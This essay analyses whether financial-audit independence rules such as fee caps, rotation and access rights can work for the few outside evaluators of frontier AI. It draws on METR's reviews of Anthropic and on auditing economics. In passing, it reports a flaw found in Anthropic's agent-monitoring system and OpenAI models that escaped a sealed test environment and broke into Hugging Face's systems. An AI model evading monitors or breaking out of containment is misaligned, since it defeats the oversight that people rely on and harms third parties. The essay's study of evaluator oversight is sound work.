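# Can audit-independence rules work when there are only a few frontier AI evaluators?

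## Who tests frontier AI models, and what does it mean for a tester to be independent?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, can build one. In the United States they are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, work for hours as autonomous agents and answer expert questions in biology and computer security, so governments and the public have reason to ask how a new model could be misused and whether it reliably does what its developer intends. The companies mostly answer those questions themselves, and outside testers do the rest. How useful the outside testers' findings are depends a good deal on how free they are to report results the developer won't like.

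### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A biologist might check whether a model's answers would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. A security engineer might have the model attack a simulated company network. An evaluator is an organisation outside the model's developer that runs these tests or reviews the developer's safety claims and practices.

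*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists several reasons for developers to bring in evaluators: confirmation (checking that the developer ran its own tests properly), robustness (addressing the same question with different methods) and supplementation (lending expertise or staff that the developer lacks). Supplementation is closer to contracting than to checking, yet a developer can fairly describe all of this work as outside testing. A statement that an outside organisation "tested" a model therefore does not show whether anybody questioned the developer's conclusions.

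An audit is broader than an evaluation. The auditor compares an organisation's claims and practices with a standard, then issues a conclusion that people without their own access can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information.

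A case from March 2026 shows why the wider scope matters. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, sent one staff member into Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify agents' traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode and quotes METR's remark that the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A test of the model alone would not have found the flaw, because it was in the company's monitoring system.

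Outside evaluators also vary in how much they can vouch for. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the top level, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They put the best current practice at level one, recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. So even an evaluator with no ties to a developer must, for now, take a fair amount on trust. Independence protects an evaluator's judgement of the evidence but does not by itself give the evaluator access to more of it.

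### Two senses of independence, and four threats to it

The vocabulary of tester independence comes from financial auditing. A company with outside investors publishes accounts. The investors cannot inspect the books themselves, so an accounting firm inspects them and signs an opinion on the accounts. The company pays that firm, and much of auditing law and professional ethics exists to make this conflict of interest tolerable.

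Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if it reaches the conclusion the evidence supports, regardless of what anyone would prefer. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all its ties to the developer would still trust it to do so. An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, it may judge fairly despite compromising ties, or have no financial conflicts but go easy on people it admires. Rules mostly address ties and incentives because outsiders can check those but can't observe an evaluator's state of mind.

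Codes of ethics for accountants sort threats to independence by source. The most obvious is financial interest. An evaluator that held shares in OpenAI, or got most of its income from OpenAI, would lose money by publishing a finding that hurt the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria that Anthropic itself wrote for the evaluators it admits. They exclude organisations that hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally.

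Familiarity can gradually weaken an evaluator's independence, even when no money changes hands. Evaluators who spend months working beside a developer's engineers may come to share the engineers' assumptions and give people they like the benefit of the doubt.

Evaluators can also end up reviewing their own work. An evaluator that helps a developer design its monitoring system has a stake in later finding that the system works. METR is already in a milder version of this position. It prototyped an approach in which developers scale their planned safeguards according to measured capabilities. Many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea, and METR assesses some of them. This need not soften METR's judgement, but an accountant would expect METR to disclose it.

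The last threat is pressure, because the developer can punish an unwelcome finding or prevent its publication. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had held the right to veto their review for METR and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after the company's comments. On that evidence, METR kept its independence in fact. Its independence in appearance is less certain, because a veto power can influence a draft before anyone uses it, and outsiders cannot tell whether this one did.

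### The evaluators and the public bodies

There are few enough private evaluators to name almost all of them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations fund most of its work, and it takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

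Apollo Research, a London organisation, specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model deceives its developer to pursue some other goal. It has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for examining models and long records of their behaviour, and it tested OpenAI's o3 model before release in 2025. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, focuses on biological risk and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic invested in 2025, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, joined METR in an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

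Accenture is a newcomer and very different from the other testers. It is one of the world's largest consulting firms, and it helps companies and governments deploy AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI arm, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether their goals and conduct match what the developer intends) and test the safeguards around them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, which is a large sum for this field. These commitments tie an evaluator's investment plans to a developer's, and Anthropic acknowledges that no one has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation. Other commercial firms also want this kind of work. Schellman, for instance, which assesses companies' cybersecurity, already sells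 accredited AI assurance.

Three public bodies matter most. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, under an earlier name, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The newer agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may provide versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The third body, the European AI Office, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

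The public and private sides of this field overlap. The UK institute both funds METR and partners with it, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. Governments also don't always work in the open. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that required a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, but on the day they were due to brief the companies, the White House would not comment on whether it planned to release the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

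The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, wrote in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Charnock and colleagues, who are would-be auditors, said much the same a year later. Both had reasons to say so, since the Forum was explaining why outside testing had limits and Charnock and colleagues were arguing for more of it. Their agreement is some evidence that evaluators are scarce, but a count of them would be better evidence.

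### How much testing is really done by outsiders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards from frontier developers to the organisation that performed it and that organisation's funders. System cards are the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests behind its release. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% are internal, meaning the developer tested its own model.

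About 166 evaluations were not internal, or a little over two per card, compared with nearly five internal ones. The same outside organisations work with several developers, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps to test its models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides most of the funding for outside evaluation. This funding is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce, but that is weak evidence of anything unusual, because donors seldom pick recipients at random and most specialised fields would probably show the same pattern.

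The paper covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer pays for outside tests but leaves them out of its system card, the paper understates the outside share of testing. If an evaluator doesn't disclose who pays it, the paper also understates how much evaluators depend on developers. A count of evaluations gives a quick run of multiple-choice questions the same weight as three weeks of determined attacks on a model, so the 68% figure measures how often developers test their own models but is a poor guide to how much of the useful evidence comes from them. As far as the public record shows, outsiders perform a minority of the tests, and they are mostly the same few organisations.

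### How evaluators came to work inside the companies

Until 2026, evaluators usually tested models remotely, by sending them questions and tasks over the internet. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with almost the same access as an employee to internal systems, documents and staff. Inspectors in banking, nuclear power and meat production have long worked on site. METR became the first embedded evaluator at a frontier developer when it spent three weeks at Anthropic.

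The second resulted from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved, and had so many records to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

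On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing for slower and more careful development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised its plan. Companies would take in embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination on safety with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for others. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pledge the same day. As part of his case, Amodei admitted that in Anthropic's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The newsletter article *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His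 Models* (Ball, 2026) highlighted that admission.

The rest of the industry followed only in part. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching commitment to give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft only signalled general support. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for independent evaluators, endorsed employee-like access and outlined minimum conditions for it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, found many open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

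The broadest promise came on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures.

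It commits the companies to four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outsider assess the same thing, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. These layers closely resemble the internal controls, internal audit, external audit and audit committee used in corporate finance.

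*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes a clause under which each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The word "partner" leaves the choice of evaluator with the company. The clause does not define "independent" or specify who pays, what the evaluator may see or whether anyone publishes the result. The evaluator's task is also narrow, because controls can operate as the developer intended and still be too weak for the model they guard.

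The Accord creates no new legal requirement. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the deal and asked who would audit the AI auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in this complaint, since Schellman sells accredited assurance that might close the gap, but the wording of the clause supports it.

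Anthropic acted on its pledge within weeks, announcing the Accenture partnership on 18 September and METR's new access on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, on terms that let Anthropic require some redactions. In the first weeks of this access, METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. By November Amodei wanted legislation to include embedded evaluators.

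Some law already calls for outside scrutiny, though not for embedding. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute's safety requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". Demand for independent evaluators is therefore growing quickly, although there is no agreed test of independence yet.

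### The rules on offer

Other industries have had decades to work out such tests. Brundage and colleagues want to import several of them into AI, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods between jobs and a supervisory body for the auditors themselves. Their long list of co-authors includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people proposing the rules would have to live under them. The main candidates are these:

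- Payment rules cap how much an auditor may earn from one client, or route the money through somebody other than the client.
- Rotation makes a client change its auditor after a set number of years.
- Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits.
- Bans on side business stop an auditor from selling consulting and similar services to the companies it checks.
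- Assignment takes the choice of auditor away from the company and gives it to a regulator, or leaves it to a lottery.
- Inspection and sanctions place a supervisor over the auditors, with power to examine their work and to fine or expel them; for auditors of companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has that job.
- Rights of access oblige a company to open its records, and sometimes its premises, whether or not it likes the inspector.

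## Why is independence harder to keep when there are few evaluators and few developers?

Most of these rules come from a market in which an auditor can afford to lose a client. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo (1981) argued that large audit firms deserve more trust because a firm with many clients has little to gain from pleasing any one of them and a lot to lose if it gets caught doing so. The United States has about five frontier developers, so her argument gives reason to worry that AI evaluators, with so few possible clients, will try to please each one.

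### What an auditor stands to lose

DeAngelo's argument, as set out in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986), starts from the fact that the first audit of a client costs more than later ones, because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Audit firms competing for a new client expect this, so they bid below cost for the first year and earn the money back later through fees that exceed their costs. Economists call this later surplus a client-specific quasi-rent, meaning income the auditor keeps only while that client stays. The client can threaten to leave and take the surplus away, which gives it some power over the auditor's judgement.

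A client's power over its auditor depends on how many other clients the auditor has. If the auditor covers up for one client and is found out, the others have reason to leave, since nobody wants to pay for an independent audit from a firm known to cheat. The surplus the auditor earns from those other clients is what DeAngelo called a "collateral bond". Suppose all clients are equally valuable and honesty would certainly lose the auditor one of them. With 100 other clients at stake, the auditor should expect to lose more than it gains from a cover-up once the chance of discovery passes 1%, but with only four others, the chance has to pass 25%.

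The bond also works only if outsiders care whether the evaluator can be trusted. A company leaves a disgraced auditor because its investors will no longer trust the accounts. An AI developer whose evaluator went easy on a rival has less reason to leave, unless governments, customers or the press would trust the developer's own safety claims less as a result. It is currently hard to say how many of them would.

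The evidence from accounting is less tidy than the theory. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, then looked for leniency where the theory most predicts it, in the local offices of the five biggest American accounting firms. No client made up as much as 0.2% of the sales its firm audited nationally, but the average client made up about 8% of the sales its local office audited. Reynolds and Francis checked which of 2,439 companies showing signs of financial distress in 1996 received a "going concern" warning, in which the auditor expresses doubt that the company will survive the next year.

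Clients that mattered more to the local office were more likely to get the warning. In a broader sample, auditors also seemed to allow these clients less freedom in the accounting estimates that companies can use to make their profits look better. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, which both grow with the client's size. They calculated that a suit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have been for more than the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms.

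So dependence on a client does not automatically make an auditor lenient, but this result may not apply to AI evaluators. An evaluator that divides its work equally among five developers depends on each for 20% of it, well above the 8% average in those offices. It is also unclear who would sue an AI evaluator over a lenient report, or how they would prove a loss. Without lawsuits, the main deterrent to leniency would be the risk to the evaluator's reputation.

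### Dependence without fees

METR is a good test of whether money is the main problem, because it has so little of the usual financial conflict of interest. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, so no developer could threaten it by withholding a fee. It isn't short of money either. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026.

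A developer could still stop much of METR's work by withholding access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model generates while working through a problem) and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. A donor can't buy any of that for METR. METR also gets free use of models from developers, but this is a lesser worry because an evaluator with $71 million could pay for much of it, at least for models already on sale.

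An evaluator also becomes tied to a developer through what it learns there. METR's staff member needed three weeks inside Anthropic to attack its monitoring system, and in October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research. Much of what evaluators learn about one company's internal systems is probably useless at another. This is DeAngelo's learning cost, and the objection that nobody has shown a learning curve seems weaker here. An evaluator that loses access loses the benefit of that learning, even if the developer never paid it.

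Evaluators and developers also have personal ties. METR's *Careers* page offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which suggests that evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool. An evaluator's employee who might want a job at Anthropic in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with the people there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, and argues that accountants' rules would probably force it to step aside.

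That answer seems too strong about social ties, given what METR has published about Anthropic. But Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that point is harder to dismiss.

Developers can also influence evaluators without punishing anyone, by choosing which ones get access. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's o1 model, points out that developers can promote particular findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. They may promote alarming findings as well as reassuring ones, because showing that a model has a frightening ability also advertises how capable it is. Dependence on access could therefore push an evaluator towards dramatic capability tests and away from duller questions about whether the company's safeguards work.

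Some evaluators depend less on developers than others. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote on the forum LessWrong that losing Redwood's official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood can do much of its research without those relationships, which gives it some protection, but work that requires a company's internal records still depends on the company's cooperation.

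### What candour costs

A small model illustrates the trade-off. Its numbers are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose access to a developer is worth A to an evaluator each year. The evaluator values next year's access at dA, the following year's at d²A, and so on, where d is a fraction called the discount factor. If the developer shuts the evaluator out from next year onwards, the evaluator loses dA + d²A + d³A + …, which adds up to dA/(1 − d). A harsh report leads to this with probability p, so the evaluator's expected loss from being candid is p × dA/(1 − d).

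Softening the report has a cost too. With probability q somebody finds out, and the evaluator loses reputation worth R. An evaluator that cares only about access and reputation will therefore be candid when

q × R > p × dA/(1 − d).

If A = 1, d = 0.8, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, losing access for good is a loss of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a one-in-five chance of that is an expected loss of 0.8. The expected loss from softening is 0.1 × R. Candour is therefore better for the evaluator only if its reputation, R, is worth more than 8, twice the value of all its future access to this developer. If a legal right of access makes it harder for the developer to retaliate and cuts p to 0.02, R need only exceed 0.8.

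The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Candour pays if R exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| A legal right of access cuts p from 0.2 to 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Better published evidence raises q from 0.1 to 0.4 | 2 |
| Access to other developers makes up for half the loss | 4 |
| A second, equally valuable developer also shuts the evaluator out | 16 |

An evaluator that lost access to one developer could probably find another to study if there were dozens, but may not be able to if there are only five, especially if it has already worked with the other four. A developer that reads a harsh report about a rival may also hesitate to give the same evaluator access.

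Scarcity probably lowers q as well. If only one or two outside organisations have seen a company's internal evidence, hardly anyone else can tell that a report was too favourable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. This remedy depends on what developers allow evaluators to publish. In its November 2026 assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

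The model also leaves out conscience, which could matter a great deal in a nonprofit whose staff mostly care about the subject. But conscience can also lead people to soften a report. Someone who thinks METR's access might one day reveal a catastrophe in the making could sincerely decide that a minor criticism isn't worth risking that access, which in the model means putting a high value on A.

### METR's account of its own restraint

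METR has described this kind of pressure in its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, but it also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details are missing without any note.

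METR explained that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". It offered the silent exit partly to preserve those relationships, and for the same reason set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

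METR's disclosure doesn't settle whether it was as quick to drop flattering claims as unflattering ones of the same quality. The rule about unflattering claims is sensible on its own, since any careful author drops a point that is both shaky and irrelevant. But if an evaluator holds criticism to a higher standard than praise, its report can be too favourable even when every sentence in it is true.

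The model is also too simple here, because it treats softening as one decision that somebody might expose. METR describes small, scattered choices, most of which leave nothing for an outsider to find. Readers can check a statement for errors, but they can hardly tell when an evaluator has left a true one out.

METR stands by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments. Its openness counts in its favour, because it could have said nothing about the pressure. But it faced that pressure even though it had no developer funding and the companies could not veto its report. An evaluator with weaker protections would presumably face more pressure.

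### When METR criticised Anthropic

There is evidence on the other side. Also in May 2026, METR published a sharp review of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about model use, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

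METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been the only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also prepared an updated version of its review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It posted both versions and recommended the original to readers, which is a simple way to keep criticism visible after a company corrects its own report.

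The October 2026 review, whose veto clause Anthropic never used, was harsher in places. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models still had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but added that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

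These reviews are good evidence that METR can publish serious criticism of Anthropic, a developer it relies on. They are also evidence about p. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months after the May review, so criticism of this kind doesn't automatically lead to expulsion.

METR's three reviews don't show what would happen after a worse verdict, because in each one METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It criticised the argument and the evidence, which is embarrassing but doesn't require a company to delay a product. A review concluding that a model was too dangerous to release, a week before a planned launch, would strain the relationship far more. A developer might also welcome some criticism because it makes the evaluator's agreement on the main point more convincing.

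Anthropic is also probably a favourable case. It invited the reviews and has publicly committed to outside scrutiny, so its tolerance of criticism is weak evidence of how a developer that has done neither would react. Readers of the published reviews also can't see what criticism an evaluator left out. Better evidence would come from comparing private drafts with the public reports, or from an evaluator that rejected a developer's main conclusion and kept its access.

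### When scarcity gives the evaluator power

The developer may not always hold the stronger position, because it may struggle to replace an evaluator when only a few are credible. Reynolds and Francis describe DeAngelo's auditor and client as a bilateral monopoly, in which each side depends on the other and both lose if they part. On this view, having few evaluators could even help an evaluator, since a well-known organisation quitting would look terrible for the developer.

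Developers have reasons to want outside evaluators. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An outside evaluator can review that information and tell the public what it concludes. Internal tests, however good, can't replace this, because the value lies in someone else vouching for the result. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator.

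In the model, this kind of need lowers p. A developer will put up with a harsh report if shutting the evaluator out would hurt it more than the report does. If going without an evaluation does the developer no harm, even mild embarrassment may be enough reason to end the relationship.

Financial auditors have much of their power because their clients can't go without them. Reynolds and Francis note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not, technically, accept a company's financial statements if the auditor has issued an adverse opinion. A listed company therefore has to fix the accounts or persuade an auditor that they are right. An AI developer in METR's pilot could leave without outsiders finding out. Developers already run most of the tests in their system cards themselves, and they can release a model on the basis of those tests.

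Evaluators could try to press companies for access by giving a bad rating to any that refuse. Shlegeris argues that a rating that assumes the worst is a poor estimate of the actual risk, and that a company can tell its staff the raters have no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, initially gave Google a low mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the scores less credible. If the evaluator instead makes its best guess, a company with something to hide does better by keeping quiet.

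A nonprofit evaluator's threat to leave is even less convincing. If METR believes its assessments help prevent disasters, leaving a company means giving up the work it exists to do, and the company knows that. A for-profit auditor might leave more easily, although it would lose the fee.

Legal duties such as Illinois's audit requirement should help, since they make it harder for a developer to go without an evaluator, but the developer may not need any particular one. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture, and it is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators is sensible because no single one covers everything, but it also means that a company unhappy with METR's reports could end that relationship and still keep its promise to use an outside evaluator.

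## Which payment rules still work when an evaluator has only a handful of possible clients?

An evaluator that charges developers can lose its fee as well as its access. Financial auditors also risk losing fees, so regulators have limited how much of a firm's income may come from one client. Audit firms can easily meet such a limit when thousands of companies need audits, but an AI evaluator with four or five possible clients usually can't.

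### Fee caps

APESB (2022), the board that sets ethical standards for Australian accountants, treats a fee that the client negotiates and pays as a threat to the auditor's independence. The profession doesn't forbid such fees, because that would end auditing as it now exists, but it limits how much an auditor can rely on any one client's fees.

In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, sets the limits in its Ethical Standard. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, explains the 2019 edition in a helpsheet. Fees from a listed company or other "public interest entity", such as a bank or insurer, must not regularly exceed 10% of the audit firm's annual income. For other clients the limit is 15%. Both audit and consulting fees count, and an auditor that expects to exceed the limit must turn the client down or resign.

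The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) also uses a figure of 15%, with milder consequences. According to legalblog.ie's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities*, an auditor that gets more than 15% of its income from one public-interest client three years running must tell the client's audit committee, so that the two can consider whether this threatens the auditor's independence. ICAEW describes a similar 15% threshold in the accountants' revised code of ethics, along with a duty to disclose fees.

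Suppose an evaluator has N clients that all pay the same amount, and gets a share x of its income from other sources. Each client then supplies (1 − x)/N of the total. To keep each client within a cap c, the evaluator needs

x ≥ 1 − N × c.

With no other income, it needs at least seven clients to meet a 15% cap and ten to meet a 10% cap.

| Equal clients | Other income needed for a 15% cap | Other income needed for a 10% cap |
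|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | none | 30% |
| 10 | none | none |

These figures are optimistic, because clients rarely pay equal amounts. If one of four clients paid twice as much as each of the others, the evaluator would need 62.5% of its income from other sources to keep that client's share at 15%.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that audit firms should avoid material dependence on any single client. They expect firms that serve frontier developers to have trouble staying under a cap of 10% or 15%, so they tentatively suggest a higher one. They note that a firm could stay under the cap more easily if it also audited less advanced AI companies or did other kinds of work.

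The threshold would have to rise to 25% to accommodate an evaluator with four equal clients. DeAngelo's argument about what a dishonest auditor stands to lose gives a rough idea of how much this would weaken the incentive to be honest. If honesty would certainly lose the evaluator a client that supplies a share s of its income, the evaluator gains from a cover-up unless the chance of discovery exceeds s/(1 − s). This break-even chance is about 11% for a client at the 10% cap, 18% at 15% and 33% at 25%.

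A 25% cap would still help by stopping an evaluator from getting half its income from one developer. But it relies on a one-in-three chance of catching a lenient evaluator, which seems unrealistic when only one or two outside organisations have seen the evidence.

Other income is more promising, depending on where it comes from. An evaluator that also checks AI systems for banks and hospitals has more to lose by cheating, because those customers might leave if they learned that it had gone easy on a developer. Consulting income reduces a developer's share of the evaluator's income just as well, but consulting clients may not care much how strict its evaluations are, and the consulting business can create other conflicts of interest.

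A strict cap would therefore favor large companies over specialist evaluators. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of the total. A specialist start-up that worked only for four developers would exceed the limit with at least one of them, and probably with all four. Yet the start-up may well know more about frontier models, and Accenture makes money by helping clients use them.

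The British standard partly addresses this. If the partner in charge of an audit draws profits from only one part of a firm, the firm must calculate the percentage for that part. Reynolds and Francis similarly studied local offices, where clients mattered much more than they did to the national firm. Applying this approach to Accenture would mean comparing Anthropic's payments with the income of Accenture's Faculty arm alone, which would give a much higher percentage.

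The British standard also lets a new firm exceed the 15% limit for up to two years if an outside reviewer checks its work before it issues the audit report, but only for clients that are neither listed nor public interest entities. The limits don't apply where legislation assigns the audit to a firm and the firm can't resign, presumably because a fee gives a client little power over an auditor it did not choose and can't replace.

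For AI, 15% would probably work better as a trigger for extra checks than as a prohibition. An evaluator above that threshold could publish its percentage and have another organisation review its draft. The reviewer would often be a competitor, since there are few other candidates, but that seems better than ignoring the dependence or disqualifying most of the specialists.

### Refusing developers' money

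A fee cap would not affect METR, because it takes no money from AI companies. METR lists among its supporters the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from funds that pool gifts from many donors, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. The UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office provide some public money. METR plans to spend its recent $71 million in commitments on projects that include risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of systems for monitoring AI agents.

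An accountant would probably treat the free model access that developers give METR as income in kind and value it at what METR would otherwise have paid. If METR published that value for each developer, readers could judge whether the gift was large enough to matter.

Refusing payment works well for METR, but it seems less likely to work for the whole field. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) called philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for an ecosystem that could grow with demand. METR's fundraising since then suggests that a well-known evaluator can raise plenty, but it is weaker evidence that a new one could. A few donors also support much of the field, so one foundation's change of strategy could hurt several evaluators at once.

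Donors may also have a financial interest in the results. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which fund the organisations that present themselves as independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, the question is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of staff members' conflicts would have materially less trust in an assessment. Bak-Coleman asks the same question about METR's donors.

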